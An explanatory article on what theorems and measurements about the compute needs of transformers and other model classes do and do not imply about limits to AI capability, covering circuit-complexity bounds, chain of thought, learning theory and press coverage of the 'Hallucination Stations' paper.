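# What results on the compute requirements of model classes do and do not imply about limits to AI capability

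## What does it mean that a class of models needs growing compute?

The compute requirement of a class of AI models is the number of arithmetic operations its members need to perform a task. It usually depends on the size of the task or the maximum error allowed. Theoretical computer scientists prove theorems about these requirements, and machine-learning researchers measure them by training or running models at several sizes. Both groups often find that the requirements grow steeply, and commentators regularly take that growth as proof that AI will stop improving. Some technical papers encourage this conclusion. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) presents five weaknesses of large language models (LLMs, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots), including hallucination and degraded reasoning, as limits that persist as the models scale. Whether a theorem or a measurement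 supports such a claim depends on which quantities are held fixed and which are allowed to grow.

### Basic terms

A model class is a set of models that share a design and a way of running. Most of the results concern transformers, the neural-network design behind nearly all current LLMs. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention combines information from different positions in the text. For example, 24-layer transformers that must answer immediately form one class, and the same transformers form another class when they can write out intermediate steps before answering.

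Compute is the number of arithmetic operations performed, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Adding two decimal numbers takes one FLOP. Training uses compute to set the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Inference uses compute every time somebody runs the trained model, with the weights fixed.

A forward pass is one run of the network, which produces one token. If a model has a billion weights and uses each in one multiplication and one addition, a forward pass takes about two billion FLOP. In a chain of thought, the model generates intermediate tokens and uses them as input before it answers. Given the problem 17 × 24, it might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then answer 408. Generating thirty intermediate tokens raises the inference compute from about two billion FLOP to about sixty billion.

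The scaling variable is the quantity that required compute grows with. For multiplication, it is the number of digits. For other tasks, it may be the input length, the number of steps or the target error.

Asymptotic notation describes how a cost grows and ignores constant factors and smaller terms. A cost is $O(n^2)$ if, for large $n$, it is at most some constant times $n^2$. It is $\Omega(n^2)$ if, for large $n$, it is at least some positive constant times $n^2$, and $\Theta(n^2)$ if both hold. A method that takes $3n^2 + 50n$ operations and one that takes $3{,}000{,}000\,n^2$ are both $\Theta(n^2)$, although for large $n$ the second takes about a million times as many operations and may be too slow to use.

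A lower bound is a proof that every member of a class needs at least a stated amount of a resource. For example, finding the largest of $n$ different numbers by comparing them in pairs takes at least $n-1$ comparisons, because every number except the largest must be the smaller one in at least one comparison, and each comparison has only one smaller number. An upper bound is weaker evidence of difficulty because it only gives the amount of the resource that one known method uses, and a better method may exist.

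Most bounds also concern the worst case, meaning the hardest inputs of a given size. Quicksort, a standard method for sorting a list of $n$ items, takes about $n^2$ steps on the least favourable orderings, but programmers still use it because it is usually faster than methods with a better worst case. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post from 2023, makes the related point that complexity theory mainly concerns methods that must handle every instance of a problem. A particular instance may contain a regularity that makes it easy.

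Theorists often state these limits in their own work. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) bounds how well various architectures can recall items from long inputs. It notes that its test uses random pairs, whereas natural language has structure that models can exploit, and that its classification of 52 architectures leaves out constant factors. The compute that LLMs actually use also doesn't have to follow the classical pattern, and *LLM Complexity* (2026) gives two counterexamples to the hypothesis that the number of tokens a model uses at inference rises in line with a problem's worst-case running time.

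### Proofs about computing, proofs about learning, and fitted laws

Expressivity proofs concern what a model class can compute with the best possible weights. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) distinguishes them from studies of trainability, because suitable weights may exist without training ever finding them. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) set out the usual assumptions in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. The numbers of layers and attention heads stay constant as the input length $n$ goes to infinity, while the vector width, the bits of numerical precision (commonly proportional to $\log n$) and the number of chain-of-thought tokens may all grow with $n$. Real models accept inputs only up to some fixed length, such as 256,000 tokens, so the unbounded $n$ is an abstraction. It lets theorists compare transformers with circuits and other standard models of computation.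 Some of the best-known proofs place transformers without chain of thought inside TC0, the class of problems solvable by threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size.

One such lower bound concerns composing functions, as in "find the employer of the landlord of Ana's sister", where each step needs the answer to the previous one. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a transformer with any fixed number of layers $L$ needs a width that grows as a power of the input length to compose $L$ functions in sequence.

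Learnability proofs concern how much data, or how much computation, a learner needs to find a good rule. The standard framework is PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct". It holds fixed a set of candidate rules $\mathcal{H}$ and looks for a guarantee that covers every possible source of data; the required number of examples then grows as the target error shrinks. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009), a set of class notes, stresses that this number depends on the target error and the permitted chance of failure, and does not depend on how the data happen to be distributed. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, state the central result for the case where some rule in the set fits the data perfectly. With $n$ examples, the best error that a learner can guarantee is, up to a constant,

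$$\min\left(\frac{\mathrm{vc}(\mathcal{H})}{n},\, 1\right),$$

where $\mathrm{vc}(\mathcal{H})$, the VC dimension, is the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. For rules of the form "yes above some cut-off, no below it" the VC dimension is 1. Whatever its value, so long as it is finite, cutting the guaranteed error from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent takes about ten times as many examples.

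Scaling laws are formulas fitted to experimental results, not proved mathematically. Researchers train a series of models with the same architecture, training method and kind of data, while increasing the number of weights, the quantity of data or the training compute. They then fit a formula to the models' losses (a measure of prediction error). The formula describes the models in the series and has often held for larger ones, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that it will. A different architecture or training algorithm can also have a different law.

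### Every budget fails somewhere

Schoolbook multiplication of two $n$-digit numbers takes about $n^2$ digit operations, because it multiplies each digit of one number by each digit of the other. That is 10,000 operations for 100-digit numbers and 100 million for 10,000-digit numbers. A budget of one million operations is enough for numbers of up to 1,000 digits, and a budget of one billion is enough for up to 31,622 digits. Growing compute therefore means that any fixed budget is too small for long enough numbers. It does not put any length out of reach, because each length needs only a finite number of operations.

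Write $C(n)$ for the least compute with which any member of a class performs a task at size $n$. That the cost grows without bound means

$$\forall B\ \exists n:\ C(n) > B,$$

or in words, for every budget $B$ there is a size that it cannot handle. A capability ceiling reverses the order:

$$\exists n\ \forall B:\ C(n) > B.$$

A ceiling is a single size that no budget can handle, which is possible only if $C(n)$ is infinite at that size. If there is a ceiling, then every budget fails at some size. But we can't infer a ceiling from the fact that every budget fails at some size, just as we can't conclude from "every whole number has a larger one" that some number is larger than all of them.

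Some ceilings on performance apply to every model. In the long run, nobody can predict more than half of a series of fair coin tosses, whatever computer they use. Other ceilings apply only to a particular class. A single threshold unit, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the sum with a cut-off, can get at most three of the four cases of "exactly one of these two switches is on" right, however long it is trained, but a network with a second layer can get all four. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) makes a similar distinction between compute requirements and ceilings. It separates problems that are intractable because of physical limits on memory and computing power from those where a transformation has destroyed information that no amount of data can restore. Adding up a restaurant bill loses information in this way, because the total doesn't determine the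 price of each dish.

Learning theory contains the same distinction, with data in place of compute. Bousquet and colleagues point out that a PAC lower bound allows the hardest data distribution to change with the sample size. *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (Hanneke, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2026) studies a seller who knows what $n$ past buyers were willing to pay and has to set a price. The standard impossibility proofs for this problem use a different two-valued distribution of buyer valuations for each $n$. For example, buyers might nearly always value the item at a dollar, and value it at a fortune so rarely that $n$ observations will probably miss it. Such a distribution exists for every $n$, but for any fixed one, the seller's expected shortfall shrinks exponentially fast as observations accumulate.

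Showing that one fixed source of data stays hard at infinitely many sample sizes is a stronger result, which Hanneke and colleagues describe as significantly more difficult to prove. Even this result need not mean that error stays above some fixed level. If the set of candidate rules contains every measurable function, no algorithm can guarantee any rate of improvement, because for any rate, however slow, some source makes learning at least that slow at infinitely many sample sizes. Yet under mild conditions there is an algorithm whose expected error goes to zero on every source that some rule fits perfectly.

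When the compute a task needs grows fast enough, large instances can be out of reach in practice even though there is strictly no ceiling. If a task takes $2^n$ operations, doubling the available operations raises the largest feasible $n$ by only one, and $n = 300$ takes more than $10^{90}$ operations, which exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. The practical limit depends on how many operations anyone can obtain, which the theorem does not establish. It also depends on the growth rate. If the task takes $n^2$ operations, a thousand times as many operations raise the largest feasible $n$ by a factor of about 32.

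The $n^2$, moreover, is the cost of the schoolbook method and not of multiplication. In 1960, as Communications of the ACM recounts, the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov challenged a seminar in Moscow to prove that no method runs in fewer than about $n^2$ steps. Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, set out to do so and instead found a method that takes about $n^{1.58}$. Split each number into a high half and a low half, $x = x_1B + x_0$ and $y = y_1B + y_0$, with $B$ a power of ten. The product contains $x_1y_1$, $x_0y_0$ and the middle term $x_1y_0 + x_0y_1$, which looks like four multiplications of half-length numbers. But

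$$x_1y_0 + x_0y_1 = (x_1+x_0)(y_1+y_0) - x_1y_1 - x_0y_0,$$

so three are enough, and repeating the trick on shorter and shorter pieces brings the exponent down from 2 to $\log_2 3$.

Later methods are faster still. CNRS, the French national research agency, estimates that multiplying two numbers of a billion digits each would take a little over thirty years with the schoolbook method on a computer that does a billion operations a second, and about thirty seconds on a laptop with the method that Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen discovered in 1971. The number of steps in the fastest known method now grows as $n \log n$, where $n$ is the number of digits. Most mathematicians think that no method can improve on this rate, according to Science News' *Mathematicians may have found the fastest way to multiply huge numbers*, but nobody has proved it.

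### What else a halt in progress would require

The technology writer Ramez Naam argued that making a mind twice as intelligent probably takes more than twice the work, perhaps four times as much or exponentially more, so an AI improving itself would make ever smaller gains. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* objects that this reasoning assumes a fixed amount of computation for each step. If each unit of compute yields a smaller gain than the last, then each doubling of intelligence takes more units than the last. These are two descriptions of the same relationship, and neither implies a point at which improvement must stop.

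Getting from growing cost to a halt takes at least four further premises:

1. The cost outruns the supply. Required compute has to rise faster than the compute that developers can buy, build or save through better algorithms.
2. The hard cases are the ones that matter. The travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities, is intractable in the worst case. *Complexity no Bar to AI* nonetheless cites solved instances of up to 85,900 cities, and a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible. A worst-case bound limits practice only where practice contains such cases and an approximate answer will not do.
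3. No other class escapes. A bound on models that answer in one forward pass does not cover models that write out their working or hand the sum to a calculator, and it may not cover a design that somebody invents next year.
4. The measured quantity is the capability in question. A theorem may concern exact recall of random pairs, and a scaling law concerns prediction loss. Someone who wants a conclusion about writing software or doing research has to show how the one bears on the other.

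## What has been proved about the compute transformers need?

A transformer with 32 layers puts every token through 32 layers, whether the question is easy or hard. Within a layer, attention and a small feedforward network update all positions at the same time, so a longer input adds parallel work but no further sequential steps. If a calculation has 1,000 steps and each needs the result of the one before, the model needs a shortcut that fits into 32 layers, or it has to write intermediate tokens, each of which allows another pass through the layers. Theorists have mainly proved limits for models that answer in one pass, with a fixed number of layers, as the input length $n$ grows without bound.

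### What one pass can compute

The standard way to measure the power of a single pass is to compare it with Boolean circuits. A circuit is a loop-free network of logic gates. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is the number of steps that must happen in sequence. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so a problem belongs to a class if, for every input length $n$, the class allows a circuit that solves it. In all the classes below, the number of gates may grow as a power of $n$.

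| Class | Gates | Depth | A problem in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | AND, OR and NOT, with any number of inputs | constant | adding two $n$-digit numbers |
| TC0 | the same, plus threshold gates, which test whether at least $k$ inputs are 1 | constant | parity: is the number of 1s odd? |
| NC1 | AND, OR and NOT, with at most two inputs | proportional to $\log n$ | evaluating a formula made of ANDs, ORs and NOTs |
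| P | AND, OR and NOT | unrestricted | working out the output of a given circuit |

Each class contains the ones above it. Mathematicians have proved that TC0 is larger than AC0, but nobody has proved that NC1, or even P, is larger than TC0.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, answering in one pass, can solve only problems in TC0. They assume that the model stores each number with about $\log n$ bits. That is enough for one position to refer to any other, but too little to pack the whole input into a single vector. The proof turns the network into a circuit layer by layer. A function of $c\log n$ bits has only $n^c$ possible inputs, so a circuit of depth 3 can compute it by looking up the answer in a table. This covers the attention scores and the feedforward networks. Attention must also add up $n$ numbers,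 which threshold gates can do in some constant depth $d_\oplus$. A transformer with $d$ layers therefore becomes a circuit of depth

$$3 + (9 + 2d_\oplus)\,d,$$

which does not depend on $n$. The circuits are also uniform, meaning that one program with very little memory can generate the circuit for any $n$. Without this condition, somebody could hard-wire a separate answer for each input length, and some families of that kind "solve" problems that no algorithm can solve.

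Real models store each number in a fixed number of bits, usually 16 or 32, however long the input is. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that constant precision, with rounding after every addition, tightens the bound from TC0 to AC0. Such a model can't count on long enough inputs. In the 16-bit format of Llama 2, for example, there is no number between 256 and 258, so the model can't spread its attention evenly over 257 tokens. AC0 circuits provably cannot compute parity, so, without any further assumption, a constant-precision transformer of fixed depth can't compute parity in one pass once the input is long enough.

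Most of the consequences people draw from the TC0 bound depend on a further, unproved assumption. The bound rules out transformers solving systems of linear equations in one pass only if TC0 differs from P. It rules out their solving propositional satisfiability (whether some assignment of true and false makes a formula true) only if TC0 differs from NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Nearly all complexity theorists believe that TC0 differs from both classes, but neither has been proved, so these tasks have not been proved impossible for a single pass.

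Merrill and Sabharwal note other limits to their result. It applies only when $n$ is large enough, so a transformer may easily solve the same problems when $n$ is small. It mainly concerns exact solutions, and it does not cover models that read their own earlier output, as every chatbot does. They also speculate that any architecture as parallel as the transformer would have similar limits. This parallelism lets developers train transformers at massive scale, but it also limits the number of sequential steps.

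Secondary accounts can omit these conditions. The survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists multi-digit addition among the things that fixed-depth transformers cannot compute in one pass. But adding two numbers is in AC0, and Li and colleagues note that even adding $n$ numbers of $n$ bits each is in TC0, so the circuit bounds don't rule out either task. The survey also attributes low scores on hard mathematics benchmarks, including GPT-5.2 Pro's 29.2 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, to the intrinsic difficulty of discrete reasoning. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version of that benchmark, according to QbitAI's "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!". The single-pass bound does not apply to models that write out long working.

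### Composing a thousand permutations

Suppose there are five cups in a row, ABCDE, and a list of $n$ shuffles. Each shuffle is one of the 120 permutations of five objects, and the task is to find the final order of the cups. If the first shuffle swaps the two leftmost cups and the second moves every cup one place to the right, and the last cup to the front, the row becomes BACDE and then EBACD. Doing them in the opposite order gives AEBCD, so the order of the shuffles matters.

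The obvious method is to carry out the shuffles one after another, which takes $n$ steps. We can do better because the grouping doesn't matter, even though the order does. We can combine the first shuffle with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, all at the same time. Each round halves the list, so 1,000 shuffles take 10 rounds (500, 250, 125, 63, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1) and a million take 20. Pairing takes less time, but the total number of combinations is still $n-1$.

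A fixed number of rounds is enough to add up $n$ numbers for every $n$, because threshold gates count many inputs at once. Nobody has found such a shortcut for composing $n$ permutations of five objects. David Barrington proved in 1986 that this problem is among the hardest in NC1, meaning that a constant-depth threshold circuit for it would yield one for every problem in NC1. Li and colleagues therefore conclude that, if TC0 differs from NC1, no fixed-depth transformer with logarithmic precision can compose arbitrarily long lists of permutations in one pass. At constant precision, the conclusion holds without that assumption, because the problem is provably outside AC0.

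The difficulty comes from the transformer's design as much as from the task. A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads its input one item at a time and carries a fixed-size memory from each item to the next. An RNN of constant size can compose the permutations, as Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna (2025) point out in *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought*. It only has to store the current order of the cups, but it needs $n$ sequential steps.

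### Writing out the steps

Li and colleagues proved that a constant-depth transformer that writes a chain of thought of $T$ tokens can solve any problem that circuits with $T$ gates can solve, for any $T$ that grows as a power of $n$. Constant precision is enough, and the width only has to grow as $\log n$.

The proof assigns one token to each gate. The position encodings, which tell the model where in the text it is, also contain the wiring of the circuit. At each step, attention retrieves the two values that the next gate needs, either from the prompt or from earlier tokens. The feedforward network computes the gate's output, and the model outputs it as the next token. The circuit's depth doesn't matter, because every written value is available to the next pass. With polynomially many tokens, the construction covers everything in P. For the permutations, a number of tokens proportional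 to $n$ is enough. However, the construction may use different weights for each $n$.

A chain of $O(\log n)$ intermediate tokens does not take transformers outside TC0, or outside AC0 at constant precision. For example, if a model writes $\log_2 n$ tokens and each can take two values, there are only $n$ possible chains. A constant-depth circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the one that the model would have written.

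Li and colleagues tested the theory by training transformers on synthetic data for three tasks that are probably sequential by nature. The first was composing permutations of five objects. The second was iterated squaring, in which the model repeatedly squares a number and keeps the remainder after dividing by a prime. Starting from 2 with the prime 997, the results are 4, 16, 256 and 731. The third was the circuit value problem, in which the model works out the output of a random circuit. Some models were trained on only the final answer. Others also had the intermediate results as training targets, but could not read them when computing the answer. The rest wrote the intermediate results and read them back. The second group of models tests whether chains of thought help only because they contain more information about the task.

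On the permutation task, transformers without a chain of thought mostly scored about 20 per cent, the same as guessing one of five symbols. With a chain of thought, transformers with few layers solved the task well. Chain of thought gave the best results on all three tasks and helped shallow models most. On modular addition, which is in TC0, shallow models also did well without it at moderate lengths. The theory predicts this pattern. But the researchers designed the chains and trained the models to reproduce them, so the experiments don't show that a model would discover useful steps by itself.

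All this takes little compute by the standards of complexity theory. A model with a billion weights uses about two billion FLOP per token, so a chain of 1,000 tokens takes about $2 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP and a chain of a million tokens about $2 \times 10^{15}$. Attention adds a term that grows with the square of the number of tokens, because the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones.

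### Adding layers, width or padding

Instead of writing more tokens, a developer can add layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that depth proportional to $\log n$ is enough to recognise any regular language, a family of problems that includes composing permutations of five objects. In these problems a machine with a fixed, finite memory can find the answer by reading the input once. Their construction combines neighbouring items in pairs, like the rounds of cup shuffles. It uses

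$$4\lceil \log_2 n\rceil + 5$$

layers. A second version repeats one block of eight layers with the same weights, so that a single model handles inputs of every length by running the block more times.

By the same formula, 32 layers are enough for up to 64 permutations, and 80 layers, the depth of the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, are enough for 262,144. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000 because it doesn't round up.) So the theorem that a fixed-depth transformer can't do this task for every $n$ is compatible with an 80-layer model doing it for a quarter of a million items. The formula doesn't establish whether training would produce the right weights.

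To find out, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on 100 million sequences of permutations, with lengths up to 1,024. They used the 60 permutations of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, which are just as hard to compose. One series of models had between 6 and 24 layers at a width of 512. In the other, all models had 6 layers and the width varied from 128 to 1,024. For each size they recorded the longest sequence $n$ on which the best model was at least 95 per cent accurate. The number of layers $d$ closely followed

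$$d = 4.8\log_2 n - 15.8,$$

and for width $w$ the fit was

$$n = 7.2\log_2 w - 41.7.$$

Doubling the length therefore took about five more layers, while doubling the width added only about seven permutations. The table below applies these formulas and the ones above to the lists of shuffles.

| Method | 1,000 permutations | 1,000,000 permutations |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise rounds | 10 | 20 |
| Layers in the proved construction | 45 | 85 |
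| Layers according to the fit | 32 | 80 |
| Steps in a sequential chain | about 1,000 | about 1,000,000 |
| Width with 6 layers, according to the fit | about $10^{43}$ | more than $10^{41{,}000}$ |

The fitted values go well beyond the experiments. The deepest models had 24 layers, corresponding to about 310 permutations, and the width formula was fitted to only four widths. Even so, the required size grows with the problem in every row of the table, and the growth ranges from 10 extra rounds to a network larger than the universe could hold. Theory supports this contrast. If depth is fixed and width grows only as a power of $n$, the transformer stays in TC0, so solving the problem by width alone needs faster than polynomial growth, again assuming that TC0 differs from NC1.

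A method that needs little of one resource can need a lot of another. Merrill and Sabharwal also show that logarithmic depth is enough to decide whether a path connects two points in a network. By their formula, a 32-layer transformer can handle 128 points and an 80-layer one about 2.1 billion, which they call practically unbounded. But for $n$ points, the construction adds $n^3$ blank tokens to the input as working space. That is about 2.1 million tokens for 128 points and about $10^{28}$ for 2.1 billion, which is too many to process even though 80 layers is a practical depth.

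Even with logarithmic depth, transformers cannot evaluate circuits or solve linear equations unless NC equals P, where NC contains the problems that circuits can solve with depth growing as a power of $\log n$. The same is true of any transformer whose depth grows as such a power. Transformers can solve these problems with chains of thought of polynomial length.

Blank tokens, also called padding or pause tokens, have a more limited effect than layers or written steps. The model processes them in parallel, so they add space but no sequential steps. London and Kanade (2025) proved in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* that a constant-precision transformer of logarithmic width computes exactly the problems in AC0 when given polynomially many blank tokens, and only some of those problems without them. With logarithmic precision, the corresponding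 class is TC0. In their experiments, two-layer transformers learned parity with blank tokens and appeared unable to learn it without them.

*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that if a padded transformer also repeats layers $O(\log^d n)$ times, it can solve exactly the problems in TC$^d$, whose threshold circuits have depth $O(\log^d n)$. Many proofs of this kind depend on details of the idealised transformer, such as the type of attention. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that many of these details have little effect on what padded transformers can compute, but numerical precision and depth have a large effect.

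Yehudai and colleagues compare these options on questions that break down into a tree of smaller questions. One of their examples asks which US state's highest mountain is the lowest. To answer it, a model has to find the highest mountain in each state and then compare them, and in harder questions the sub-questions have sub-questions of their own. Evaluating a logical formula is a special case. If TC0 differs from NC1, fixed-depth transformers can't answer all such questions in one pass. For trees with $n$ nodes and a depth of about $\log n$, they found that:

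- A transformer that answers directly needs about $\log n$ layers. The number of operations is $O(n^2\log^2 n)$, but with unlimited parallel hardware the running time is only $O(\log n)$.
- A two-layer transformer can answer by writing $n$ tokens. The bound on total operations is the same, and the parallel running time is $O(n)$.
- An RNN needs a memory of about $\log n$ numbers if the nodes come in a favourable order, and then uses only $O(n\log n)$ operations. With an unfavourable order its memory has to grow in proportion to $n$.

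Chain of thought and extra depth therefore have the same bound on total compute here, but differ in how long the user waits. The number of tokens also depends on the method. An earlier construction for arithmetic rewrote the whole expression after each step, which takes $n + (n-1) + \dots$ tokens, or about half a million for $n = 1{,}000$. The construction by Yehudai and colleagues writes only the result of each sub-question and needs 1,000 tokens, although its input format helps more by marking the tree structure. It is still unknown whether fewer than $n$ tokens would be enough at logarithmic precision.

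### How much one layer can pass on

Other proofs work by counting bits, so they don't depend on unproved conjectures about circuits. Suppose a text lists the landlord of each of $N$ people and the employer of each of $N$ landlords, then asks for the employer of Ana's landlord. In a one-layer transformer, the final position gathers information from the rest of the text only once. At that point, it has the information that the question is about Ana, but not who her landlord is. To guarantee a correct answer, it would have to collect the whole table of employers.

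An attention layer can pass only a limited amount of information to the final position. If the layer has 32 heads and each passes on 128 numbers of 16 bits, the final position receives about 65,000 bits. A table that assigns one of $N$ employers to each of $N$ landlords contains $N\log_2 N$ bits. That is about 10,000 bits for $N = 1{,}000$ and about 133,000 for $N = 10{,}000$, so the larger table contains more than the final position can receive.

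*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) turns this argument into a theorem. The theorem applies only to a single layer and to functions whose domain is larger than the layer's parameters, and it proves only that the layer has some probability of error. The paper also shows that, to compose functions many times, the chain of thought must grow at least in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$. It describes complexity results like these as "mere warnings" about what will be solvable in practice.

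Real models have dozens of layers, so the extension to several layers matters more. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) treats each layer as one round in which the positions exchange messages of limited size, and proves that composing a sequence of functions is hard when there are too few rounds. Yehudai and colleagues describe the result as showing that transformers with $L$ layers are strictly weaker at this task than transformers with $L+1$. The limit applies to a fixed number of layers, and by the same theorem one more layer overcomes it.

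A limit on information can also remain when running time is unlimited. *The Expressivity Limits of Transformers* studies which sequences a model can produce in response to some prompt. The maximum length of sequence that prompts can reliably produce grows only linearly with prompt length, and beyond a threshold the share of sequences that at least one prompt can produce falls exponentially. Experiments on Pythia, Llama and Qwen models confirmed both patterns. Counting makes such a result plausible, because a deterministic program given ten-token prompts can produce at most as many outputs as there are ten-token prompts, which is a vanishing share of all million-token texts. The limit therefore applies to reproducing arbitrary text exactly. Nearly all million-token texts are gibberish, so the share that a model can produce is little evidence of whether it can write a useful program or a correct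 proof.

### What Turing completeness leaves open

The early proofs that transformers are Turing complete, which seem to show that transformers have no computational limits, assumed infinite precision. This assumption lets a single number hold an unlimited amount of information. A system is Turing complete if it can carry out every calculation that a Turing machine can, where a Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer with a finite set of rules and an unlimited tape to write on. Merrill and Sabharwal regard infinite precision as unrealistic, and their TC0 bound shows that transformers can compute much less in a single pass without it.

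Later proofs dropped infinite precision and allowed an unlimited chain of thought. According to *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), most of them still construct a different transformer for each maximum input length, while in practice people use one model for inputs of all lengths. Qiao and colleagues prove that a single fixed transformer with finite precision is not Turing complete, even with a chain of thought. It cannot do arithmetic on expressions of arbitrary length. One reason is that its rounded position encodings start to repeat on very long inputs, and another is that small attention weights round to zero.

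They also consider a fixed transformer with infinite precision and $L$ layers. If one token of an $n$-token input changes, other than the last, the model's output changes by at most

$$C\,\frac{(\ln n)^{L-1}}{n},$$

where $C$ depends on the model. On long enough inputs this approaches zero, so the model can't confidently give different answers to two questions that differ in a single digit. "Long enough" is doing a great deal of work in that statement. With $C = 1$ and 32 layers, the bound is still above 1 at $10^{67}$ tokens. The theorem settles what happens as $n$ goes to infinity and says almost nothing about a context window of a million tokens. By the same standard no laptop is Turing complete, since its memory is finite.

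The positive theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. They also do not guarantee an answer within a useful time, because a Turing-complete system may need more steps than anyone can run. Turing completeness alone therefore does not imply unlimited AI capability.

Qiao and colleagues also show that for every Turing machine there is an agent built from transformers that gives the same results on inputs of any length. The agent runs in a loop and consists of finite-precision transformers that choose and execute actions, an external memory, and simple tools. Each transformer still has a fixed size and precision, but it no longer has to hold the whole problem in its context. It can store intermediate results in the external memory, which can grow with the problem, and return to them later.

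## Does the cost of one pass through a model limit what agents can do?

An AI agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly and lets it act between calls, for example by searching the web or running code. In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue that the amount of computation in one run of the model limits what an agent can do. They claim that agents can't correctly carry out tasks that take more operations than the model's core calculation, and can't check other agents' work on those tasks. The paper appeared in July 2025 but got little attention until January 2026, when WIRED reported on it and other outlets presented it as a mathematical limit on AI.

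### The argument and its reception

Suppose a prompt has $N$ tokens and the model represents each token as a list of $d$ numbers. In each layer, attention takes about $N^2 \cdot d$ operations, and other parts of the calculation take about $N \cdot d^2$. Sikka and Sikka mention both terms but keep only $N^2 \cdot d$, because they expect $N$ to be much larger than $d$ in general. They then treat $N^2 \cdot d$ as the model's whole budget for a task, and give three examples of tasks that exceed it:

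- listing every string of $k$ tokens that can be made from a set of $n$ tokens, of which there are $n^k$
- multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices, which takes about $n^3$ operations with the schoolbook method
- checking, as one agent might do for another, that a proposed travelling-salesman route is the shortest possible.

Their Theorem 1 states that if a prompt of length $N$ contains a task "of complexity $O(n^3)$ or higher", where $n < N$, then an LLM or an LLM-based agent "will unavoidably hallucinate". For the proof, they cite the time-hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965.

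The time-hierarchy theorem makes precise the idea that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. In its modern form, it applies to two running times $f(n)$ and $g(n)$, such as $n^2$ and $n^3$, when $f(n)\log f(n)$ grows more slowly than $g(n)$ and a machine can use $g(n)$ as a timer. There is then a yes/no problem that some Turing machine solves in time $g(n)$ but no Turing machine solves in time proportional to $f(n)$.

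To prove this, we build a machine $D$ that reads the description of a program, runs that program on its own description for up to $g(n)$ steps, and gives the opposite answer. Suppose a faster program $P$, with running time $f(n)$, always gave the same answers as $D$. If we give $D$ a description of $P$, padded with blanks so that $n$ is large enough, $D$ has time to finish running $P$ and gives the opposite answer. So $P$ doesn't always agree with $D$.

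The theorem therefore guarantees that hard problems exist, but it doesn't show that any familiar task is one of them. For instance, multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes about $n^3$ steps with the schoolbook method, but Volker Strassen found a method in 1969 that takes about $n^{2.81}$.

The press coverage mostly left out the details of the argument. Futurism's *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds* noted that the paper had not been peer reviewed, but described Vishal Sikka as adamant that LLMs have a "hard ceiling". In Poland, Geekweek's *AI zderzy się ze ścianą. Udowodnili, że nie może rosnąć w nieskończoność* ("AI will hit a wall. They have proved that it can't grow forever") extended the result to whether more data and hardware will produce human-level AI, which Sikka and Sikka don't discuss. In Romania, HotNews.ro's *Un nou studiu susține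 că inteligența artificială dezvoltată în prezent se va* relayed a Gizmodo article that said LLMs may still improve but have a much lower ceiling than AI companies admit.

The *Financial Express* opinion piece *The ceiling problem* comes closer to the mathematics. It compares the time-hierarchy theorem to the impossibility of finishing a thousand-piece jigsaw in the time a ten-piece one takes, and concludes that scaling and chains of agents raise the ceiling but do not remove it. The comparison is good, but people do finish thousand-piece jigsaws by spending more time on them. Likewise, if every increase in compute raises the limit, then harder tasks require more compute but are not permanently out of reach.

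### The cost of a token and the cost of a task

An LLM also spends more time on a task when it writes a longer answer. The $N^2 \cdot d$ in the argument is the cost of a single token, as Sikka and Sikka acknowledge when they describe the model picking each token by a separate calculation. By their own formula, an answer of $T$ tokens takes at least

$$T \cdot N^2 \cdot d$$

operations. (In practice, models store and reuse most of the work on earlier tokens, so the true cost is lower, but it still grows with $T$.) The time-hierarchy theorem needs a limit on the total running time. If $T$ can be as large as the task requires, $N^2 \cdot d$ is not such a limit.

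In yonkeltron's forum thread about *Hallucination Stations*, the commenter hwayne compares the paper's mistake to saying that a processor can't sort a list because it does a fixed amount of work per clock cycle. The commenter adds that, with enough predictions, an LLM can eventually solve any problem that an algorithm can solve. This second claim is too strong for a single fixed model, because Qiao and colleagues proved that a finite-precision transformer fails on long enough inputs even with a chain of thought. The objection to the paper's proof needs only the weaker claim that many passes can do more than one, which the theorems on chain of thought establish if TC0 differs from P.

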